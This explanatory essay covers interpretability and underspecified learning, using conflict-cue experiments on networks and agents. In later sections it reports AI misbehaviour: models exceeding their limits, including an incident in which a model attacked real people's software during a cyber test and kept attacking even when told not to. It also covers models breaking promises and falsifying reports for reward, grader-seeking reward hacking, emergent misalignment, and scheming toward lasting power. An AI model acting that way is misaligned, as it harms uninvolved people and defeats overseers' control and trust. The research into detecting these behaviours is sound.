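*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, separates theories that emphasise *information*, or what produces a state, from those that emphasise *use*, or what the state then does. Information-based theories also differ over whether past or current correlations matter. The choice matters for our unit if the network moves to a place where red squares are common, because the unit then correlates better with redness than with roundness, although it correlated perfectly with both in training.

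Other philosophers try to determine what a state represents without appealing to its history. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties a state's content to its role in a simplified causal model of the system. For our network, a model with the single variable "red" predicts the answers to all four figures, while a model with "circle" fails on two of them. The unit's content would therefore be "red". This summarises the network's behaviour well, but it gives no basis for calling the answer to a red square a mistake.

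*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the relations among a system's states could determine what they represent. If the network's states have the same distinctive pattern of similarities as colours do, this is a reason to think that they represent colours. With many colours and shapes, the pattern for colour might well differ from the pattern for shape. But if the only figures are red circles and blue squares, the patterns are the same, because colour and shape sort the figures into the same two groups.

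For the same reason, a colour follower and a shape follower could have perfectly matching patterns of activity on the training pictures. Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that large models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of reality. The evidence is that models increasingly match in which inputs they represent as similar. Landau and Keren argue that this doesn't establish what any internal state represents. They also cite 2026 work in which many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

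Some philosophers ask first whether language models represent anything at all. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that they do, partly because training resembles selection. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the game, but it leaves open whether a state means "this square is black" or "the moves so far would make this square black". No list of moves could separate the two, because the moves determine the position.

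A language model's words may be easier to interpret than its internal states. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) considers Millikan's view that a word gets its meaning from a convention between speakers and hearers. On that view, when a network prints "circle" for every red figure, the word could still mean circle, even if the network's internal state means "red".

### Are goals in the eye of the observer?

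A goal also has content, and some researchers doubt that there is any objective fact about which goal a system has. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that we can describe anything with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such descriptions as meaningless, we need a standard for what counts as pursuing a goal. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of standard is arbitrary, and so is the choice of where to draw the boundary around the system. In the example of the photograph in front of the camera, the photograph and the real circle are the same input if the system is the network alone. If the camera is part of the system, they are different inputs that lead to the same response.

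Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any measurement reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. Their example is a mouse that heads for some cheese in a maze. Its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might also find cheese by looking for something yellow, without being aware of cheese as such.

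Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to work out each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They may be right, but the result doesn't rule out a fact about which task each network had learned. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed it.

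The arguments are stronger as criticisms of the word "goal" than as doubts about what a system would do. Whether a mouse would turn towards a yellow sponge doesn't depend on what we call its goal. Likewise, our network outputs 1 for a red square whichever frame we choose.

### When every response is known

Suppose we could predict the network's answer to every possible picture and how further training would change each answer. Deciding that the unit means "circle" rather than "red" would not alter any of these predictions. Daniel Dennett thinks this kind of indeterminacy is harmless. Papineau thinks content really is indeterminate in creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires, perhaps including frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we still need to resolve similar questions about human minds.

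For colour and shape, Dennett seems to be right. Designers who want a network that detects circles have the same reason to retrain it whether they think it misrepresents red squares as circles or correctly represents them as red.

Content could matter more when we judge whether a system is honest. Williams and colleagues note that, on the usual definition, a liar says something they do not believe. Suppose a system reports a red circle on the table when its camera is pointed at a photograph. The system might be mistaken about the table, or it might have detected the photograph and reported a circle anyway. Its behaviour in some other situations would normally differ between these two cases, for example if someone offered it a reward for finding the photograph. If two systems would respond identically in every such situation, only their history could make one a liar and the other mistaken.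 That might affect whether we blame them, but not how we should expect them to behave.

Nobody knows all of a system's responses, so people use claims about content to predict the ones they haven't seen. Someone who reads that a unit "represents circles" will expect it to stay inactive for a red square. On Millikan's theory, the claim can be true and the prediction false, because the unit can represent circles but respond to red. Anyone who checks a network should therefore state separately what activates a unit and what made that response useful in training.

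## How do inputs with conflicting cues reveal what a network learned, and what have they shown?

The two-cue network's answers to a red square and a blue circle are enough to show which of the four rules it follows. For example, if it answers 1 to the red square, it follows either "red" or "red or a circle", and its answer to the blue circle shows which.

The testing needed to identify the learned rule grows quickly with the number of cues. If k yes/no cues always agree in training, training determines the answers for only two of the 2^k possible combinations, all yes and all no. The other 2^k − 2 combinations can each have either answer, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the training data.

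| Cues | Figures missing from training | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 30 | about 1 billion |
| 10 | 1,022 | about 4 × 10^307 |

Without further assumptions, ten cues would require 1,022 tests, because the network's answer to one figure doesn't restrict its answers to the others. If the network is assumed to follow exactly one of the ten cues, four tests are enough. Each cue can be on or off in each of the four test figures, which gives sixteen possible patterns, so every cue can have a different one. The network's four answers then match the pattern of the cue it follows.

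Six of the sixteen patterns match no cue, and observing any of them would show that the assumption was wrong. But a wrong assumption can also go unnoticed. If colour has the pattern 1100, shape has 0110 and size has 1110, a network that follows "red or a circle" answers 1110, just as it would if it followed size. A large blue square would distinguish the two rules, but an investigator would know to try it only after thinking of the combination. Every practical test therefore depends on a judgement about which rules are plausible.

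### Confusion and accidental changes

A network may give a wrong answer to a conflict input just because the input is unfamiliar. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, found errors of this kind using small black-and-white pictures in three classes. One cue was a scatter of pixels, which could be even, central or in a corner. The other was a set of three symbols, such as two pluses and a cross. A network trained on symbols alone correctly classified every new symbol picture, but only 68 per cent of pictures that also contained a scatter. The network had never seen a scatter in training, and both cues in these pictures indicated the same class, so the errors cannot have come from following the scatter and must have arisen because the extra pixels interfered with recognising the symbols.

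When a network can give more than two answers, its errors can help show what it learned. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of object, so that a picture of one kind could carry the texture that went with another. Networks trained with textures that matched the object no more often than chance named the object in 30.5 per cent of their answers and the texture's class in 6.8 per cent. The other 63 per cent named neither. These networks did not follow texture, but there is little basis for saying that they followed the object, because they failed to recognise it most of the time.

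A yes/no task has no third answer, so the investigator must check the network's ability separately. The earlier control for marks left by editing, which repaints a red circle in the same red, can also serve as this check.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal version of this check for agents. An agent may take a route because it is pursuing some goal, though perhaps the wrong one, or because it is a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it without any goal. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires both that the agent earns little reward in the new setting and that its route is more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is a device.

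Langosco and colleagues tried this on artificial routes through a small grid. When the goal had moved and the route led efficiently to its old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced it. When the route wandered at random from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also depends on which goals the investigator includes in the list.

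### Coins, corners and gems

The best-known experiments with agents date from 2021 to 2023 and used small networks that played simple video games. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, an agent running to the end of the level could still touch it by accident, so they worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the visible coin somewhat more often than that. The coin therefore had some influence on its behaviour, and "move right" only approximately describes what it had learned.

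The agent's behaviour would also have fitted the goal of reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish this goal from moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and always went through and kept going. The system's *critic*, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different proxies from the same levels.

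Conflict inputs can also be used in training. When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The method worked less well in a maze experiment, where an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training changed this only once the region was quite large, probably because an agent that heads for the corner loses little if the cheese is close by, whereas an agent that runs past the coin gets nothing.

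Langosco and colleagues used another maze for a test similar to our red-square one. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result more closely and found that the two objects differed in other ways. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used a smaller maze without dead ends, then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in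 over 10 million episodes.

Their explanation depends on how computers store colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line on a black background by using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. The choice makes no difference in training, but it determines what the agent can detect later:

| Choice in the test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
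|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. With textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. With black backgrounds, agents were split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line.

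If the explanation is right, some agents that seemed to value colour above shape went to the gem because they couldn't detect the red line. The important difference was then between two channels that people don't perceive separately, rather than between colour and shape, which a person would naturally think to test. The explanation is incomplete, though, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that shape also mattered to it.

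Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured ability separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96, so an agent that reaches the gem in 4 steps can navigate to it. They also measured accidental contact and found that agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible one about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80 per cent of trials may therefore always prefer it.

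### Cues that are equally good

A network with several reliable cues may use one and ignore the rest. Wolnitza and Dellen trained networks on pictures in which the scatter and the symbols both indicated the class. In a typical case, the network classified 96 per cent of pictures correctly from the scatter alone, but only 33 per cent, the rate for guessing, from the symbols alone. When the scatter indicated the wrong class in 23 per cent of pictures, the network classified 76 per cent correctly, about as many as a network that followed only the scatter would.

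A network *trained* with 23 per cent of the scatters wrong used both cues, scoring 77 per cent on the scatter alone and 85 per cent on the symbols alone. The network could learn the symbols, but they were unnecessary when the scatter was always right. Learning speed is a plausible explanation, since networks trained on a single cue needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter and 849 to learn the symbols.

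In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested more systematically which cues networks choose. One version of their design has three colours, three shapes and three sizes. In training, the first colour always appears with the first shape and the first size, and the second and third are matched in the same way. After training, they showed the network all the other combinations. If a figure has the first size, the second shape and the third colour, an answer of 1 suggests that the network used size, 2 suggests shape and 3 suggests colour.

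They scored each network once for every cue, using figures that covered all combinations of the cues. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100 per cent when colour determines the right answer. It scores 33.3 per cent when shape does, because only a third of the figures of each colour have the matching shape. On simple figures with four cues, three very different types of network all scored close to 100 per cent for colour. Two of them ignored the other cues, and the third also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The order was stable across ten random starts, and when colour was no longer useful, size took its place.

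Scimeca and colleagues explain this order by complexity, which they estimated from the size of the smallest network that could learn each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They also shifted the weights of networks that had learned shape by various amounts, then retrained them on pictures in which all the cues agreed. The larger the shift, the more the retrained networks relied on colour. This suggests that many more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than a shape rule.

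Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally good cues. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect scores on training-like pictures, and they suspect an additional, unlabelled cue. A mixture of the three could also explain the scores. For example, a network that follows the majority of three yes/no cues is always right when all three agree. Over all eight combinations, it agrees with each cue in six, so it would score 75 per cent when tested on any one cue.

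These experiments gave the cues equal reliability. Park and colleagues varied it. They kept several pretrained image networks fixed and trained only a final classifier on their outputs, using the photographs with overlaid textures:

| Texture matches the object in training | Correct on training-like pictures | Named the object when cues conflicted | Named the texture's class when cues conflicted |
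|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

The score that engineers usually look at rose as the classifier relied more on texture. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures did not help. When the texture was perfectly reliable, the classifier named the object in only 6 per cent of the degraded pictures where object and texture conflicted. Its reliance on texture depended on how well the texture predicted the answer.

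### Networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return any of many equally good predictors. This is easiest to see in a standard model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average length of an infection. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 with infections that last ten days, but also β = 1.2 with infections that last one day. At the peak, the model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show that the forecast depends on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happens to start.

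One study found the same sensitivity in large networks. The researchers trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not predict which networks would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

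D'Amour and colleagues had 100 versions of a language model rate how similar two sentences were. The versions were about equally good at this, with ratings that correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman, and measured how closely the models' associations between gender and occupation followed American employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

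Two networks can have equal scores without being observationally equivalent. Pairs of the image classifiers gave different answers to 16 per cent of the *ordinary* test pictures, so comparing their individual answers could have revealed that they were following different rules, without any special test. A wide spread of results on pixelated pictures shows that the training procedure left something undecided, which is a good reason to look for more specific conflict inputs, but it does not identify what each network follows.

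Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every string labelled "true" was properly nested and so had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every string labelled "false" had unequal numbers and so was not properly nested. A network could therefore classify the training strings by checking either the counts or the nesting. The two rules conflict on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. On 1,000 conflict strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and only three followed the nesting rule every time.

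Another 18 networks followed a rule that was not on the list, answering "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. That rule gives the wrong answer for half of the false strings in training, so these networks must have been doing something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kinds of strings that appeared in training.

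These 18 networks' answers matched the nesting rule on about 55 per cent of the conflict strings, which looks like guessing. Li and colleagues found the pattern because the networks agreed with one another on almost every string. A network that scores near chance on conflict inputs can therefore still be following a definite rule, and that rule need not fit the training data.

The random seed affects training through both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Li and colleagues varied these separately and found that both mattered about equally. Changing either one could shift, by more than 90 percentage points, the share of conflict strings that a network classified by nesting. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image networks that all started from the same weights, so only the order of the examples varied. For one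 of the best designs, four of five training runs did well on all three new sets of pictures and the fifth did much worse. For another, three runs did well and two did much worse.

A test result can also go out of date if training continues, so a network that is trained further needs to be tested again. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tracked language models that could learn either a rule based on word order or one based on grammatical structure. Some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between them, even though accuracy on training-like sentences stayed steady. Park and colleagues found that networks that had named the texture's class in 7 per cent of conflicts did so in 83 per cent after a single pass through new training data with highly reliable textures.

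### Narrow rules and broad ones

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave badly". Questions unrelated to code are conflict inputs for these two rules.

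According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Neither the narrow rule nor the broad rule in its simplest form describes the model well, because the narrow rule predicts no misaligned answers to these questions and the broad rule predicts far more than the model gave.

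Small changes to the training examples can alter the result. A referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for the study that the effect does not appear if the users in the examples deliberately ask for insecure code. The code can be just as insecure, but the examples now also fit the rule "do what the user asks".

Models can learn the narrow rule. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, describes models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained these models with a penalty for changes in behaviour in other domains, which in effect brings conflict inputs into training. In the conference paper that followed, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.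 This would explain why training without the penalty tends to produce the broad solution.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. They tried only a few kinds of schedule on one model and dataset, so other methods might still find a narrower solution.

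Zhang and colleagues also raise a new version of the ability problem. Fine-tuning may make a model forget some of its earlier safety training, and its behaviour would then get worse even though it had learned no rule about behaving badly. They found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers that readers had rated lowest caused more misalignment, as the broad rule predicts, but the answers rated *highest* also caused some. Good answers seem unlikely to teach a model to behave badly, but they might well displace what it had learned before.

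Papers also differ on how robust the effect is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three families of models and at many sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds it very sensitive to details of the data. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could again switch between misaligned and aligned. The two papers' findings are compatible, since an effect can occur in many models and still depend on details in each. But length was an unnoticed cue, so anyone comparing a narrow rule with a broad one should check such surface features first.

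### Could known preferences replace the test?

If networks always chose the simplest cue, engineers could predict which cue a network follows without showing it a conflict input. Scimeca and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since colour came first in all three types of network and across ten random starts. Earlier work that they cite found that the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b are constants, so complex functions are rare. But this is only an upper limit, so a particular simple function could also be rare, and a network could follow either of two cues of similar complexity.

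Measuring simplicity also depends partly on conflict inputs. To find out how large a network each cue needed, Scimeca and colleagues had to train networks on labels that followed one cue and not the others, which requires pictures in which the cues disagree. Anyone who has such pictures can usually test the network in question on them directly.

Which rules count as simple also depends on the network. In the bracket task, Li and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. No LSTM learned the counting rule, but about a quarter of the Transformers followed it perfectly. Of those 66 Transformers, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, should favour simple rules. It made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in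 those with two.

What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on its earlier training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models trained on artificial tasks, each of which had a normal and a misaligned version. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the misaligned version of one task and measured how far the misalignment spread to the others. For an easy task, the amount of misaligned material in the original training made little difference. For a hard one, the spread seemed to depend on the model having seen such material before, which engineers could not tell from the fine-tuning data alone.

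Li and colleagues used a network's depth, width and weight decay to predict whether it would lean towards nesting. When they had already tested other networks with the same settings, they could rank a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95 per cent of the time. For settings they had not tested, the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Engineers who retrain the same design on similar data can therefore learn a lot from earlier conflict tests, but those tests may be of little use once the design changes.

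Expert judgement has not filled this gap. Before the results on emergent misalignment came out, researchers asked experts to predict them in a preregistered survey, and the experts failed. They might do better now that the effect is well known, but the next surprise may involve a pair of rules that nobody has compared yet.

A prediction that holds for most networks can still be wrong about a particular one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the seed. Only one agent was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 is like this, an engineer who tested 100 others would have an 82 per cent chance of finding none.

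## How can one tell what a language model is pursuing when several motives predict the same behaviour?

Suppose a company trains a language model to write code and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of tests. By the end of training, the code nearly always passes. The model might be aiming to write code that works, to pass tests, or to get reward however it can. It might also have a different aim and perform well so that the company will deploy it. It is hard to construct an input that separates these motives, because the model's response also depends on what it believes about its situation.

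A *motive* here is a tendency to choose actions that, according to the model's information, will lead to a certain result. A *belief* is information that the model acts on. Neither word implies that the model has feelings or that a separate part of the network stores goals.

### Three ways to earn the most reward

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives training will produce. It treats a trained system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that each influence what the system does in some situations. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, we work out what a system with that motive would do, then trace whether those actions give the motive more influence over the finished system.

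For example, suppose 2 per cent of the company's tests are faulty and accept only wrong code. A system that always aims for correct code passes 98 per cent of the tests, but one that aims to pass tests can pass them all. Training therefore slightly favours a system that aims to pass tests, even though the designers wanted one that aims for correct code.

At least three kinds of motive can produce the best-rewarded behaviour. A *reward-seeking* system does what it believes the grader (the person or program that scores it) rewards. A *scheming* system aims at something it can get only after training, such as lasting power, and earns reward because the company deploys systems that perform well. A third possibility is a bundle of habits. A system might try to make tests pass when it writes code and agree with the user when it chats, which could be enough for full reward if training contained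 only coding and chat.

As with colour and shape, behaviour in training cannot separate motives that always call for the same actions there. They lead to different predictions elsewhere:

| Motive | Developers credibly offer high reward for harmful conduct | Real use, with nobody checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts, even if the developers will then retrain it | Unclear, but may act as if grading continued |
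| A later end | Probably declines, to avoid retraining | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A bundle of habits | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Depends on the habits; may be much as in training |

The offer in the middle column is a conflict input for motives. It works well for exposing a reward-seeking system, but it doesn't distinguish a careful scheming system from one with the motives its designers intended, because both would decline the offer.

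Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayes' rule. A motive's success in training corresponds to the evidence, and everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to develop goes into a prior. When motives succeed equally well, their relative likelihood depends on the prior, and the arguments about it conflict. A single general aim may take less of the network to represent than a long list of habits, and it also works on unfamiliar tasks. Many possible long-term ends would lead a system to perform well in training, which seems to favour scheming. But scheming takes extra reasoning about why good performance is useful, and habits take the least reasoning, so pressure for speed would favour habits. Many current models probably finish training without discovering some tricks that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text beforehand.

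Critics object that counting possible ends proves nothing without an account of how networks learn. That seems right, since the relevant quantity is the share of possible weights that leads to each motive, which is much harder to estimate for motives than for colour and shape. They also object that a system of any of the three kinds could behave well or badly in use. A scheming system, for instance, might have benign ends and game its training only to preserve them. One reply is that it would still resist correction, whereas a reward-seeking system probably has more limited aims. Critics also point out that companies now shape language models partly by training them on written descriptions of good character, which looks unlike selection by reward. One can treat this training as another kind of selection, or as part of the prior, but the explanatory model then makes fewer definite predictions.

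The model's developers acknowledge that its main limit is that it leaves out reflection. A capable system might reason about its own motives and revise them, and they think this could be the most important influence. Motives might also spread between copies of a system through shared memory after training. The order of events in training can matter too, because a system penalised early for a trick may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Companies also test their systems and retrain those that fail, which removes some bad motives but favours any scheming system that is good at passing the tests.

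We can attribute motives, like goals, to anything with outputs, so calling a system "reward-seeking" is informative only if it lets us predict what the system would do when its beliefs about reward change.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar risks. Their post gives an example of the behaviour they wanted to measure. A model late in training was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained apparently stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

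Written reasoning of this kind is useful evidence, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. The researchers also considered telling a model what its grader prefers, but they judged this an unreliable measure because models can be suspicious of claims in their instructions. Instead, they trained the model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a false claim as true.

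One experiment used two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact expression called a *list comprehension* and a longer *for-loop*. The procedure was as follows:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on documents implying that graders reward comprehensions and that another authority, such as the model's developer, prefers loops.
3. Train the other copy on matching documents with the two preferences exchanged.
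4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses comprehensions rather than loops.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, developer prefers loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, developer prefers comprehensions),

where "rate" is how often the copy with those beliefs uses comprehensions. If the rates are 80 and 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

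A single copy would not be enough. If a model used more comprehensions after reading that graders like them, it might be seeking reward. But it might also have inferred that users like them, or the documents might just have brought comprehensions to the fore. A simple calculation shows how the contrast helps. Suppose the model would use comprehensions b per cent of the time anyway, reading about them adds m, the grader's preference moves the rate by g in its own direction, and the developer's preference moves it by d. The two rates are

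b + m + g − d and b + m − g + d,

so the gap is 2(g − d). The original habit and the effect of mere exposure both cancel. The documents also state that the developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, which leaves the model little reason to infer that the developer shares the grader's taste.

The gap is relative, so a model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, as does one that strongly follows both. It therefore helps that Højmark and colleagues set the grader against several other authorities (the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation) and also set those authorities against one another.

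They applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between other authorities stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone with a preference.

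The same method can be applied to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned from documents that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly at the early checkpoint, but by the late checkpoint a copy's honesty depended heavily on which documents it had learned from. A model could therefore score well on an ordinary honesty test merely because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

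Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose motives they already partly knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to exploit weaknesses in their grading. In one, based on OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the other, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's judgement that this model had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please.

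### Is an instilled belief a clean intervention?

Repainting a red circle blue is a clean test if nothing else in the picture changes. Training a model on thousands of documents is a much bigger intervention, and it could affect behaviour in ways unrelated to a belief about the grader.

The documents might teach behaviour directly. Those in the honesty experiment described an agent that earned reward by secretly breaking a rule, or by admitting failure, and the model might copy the agent. Copying alone does not easily explain the results, because the early checkpoint learned from the same kind of documents but changed its behaviour little. However, a late checkpoint might be better at acting on what it has read.

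Another possibility is that the late checkpoints accepted the claims about graders more readily. They had been through more graded training, so the documents may have fitted better with what they had already learned. The grader gap would then grow even if the underlying motive stayed the same. The flat gaps between other authorities are evidence against a general increase in belief, but not against one specific to graders. Measuring how firmly each copy held each belief would help separate the two explanations.

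These worries are less serious because, in tests on models with known motives, the method found the right authority when there was one. Those results are less useful for comparing the size of the gap between models. A 40-point gap in o3 need not indicate the same strength of motive as a 40-point gap in gpt-oss-120b, whose unmodified version already had a 33-point gap.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds of model would side with the grader. The contrast therefore separates following the grader from following the developer, but even a perfectly clean result could not by itself separate reward-seeking for its own sake from scheming.

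### Did the model think its targets were simulated?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, faced this problem in practice in July 2026. It was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had given them access to the real internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

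The model called the people it was targeting "personas" during the attack. This suggests that it avoids harming real people but mistook these for part of the exercise. It might instead complete its task whether or not the people are real. Both explanations fit the original run. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

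Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to distinguish between the explanations by replaying the incident. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model carry on from each edited summary or asked it direct questions. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

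Once the summary contained about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 in which the summary contained all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

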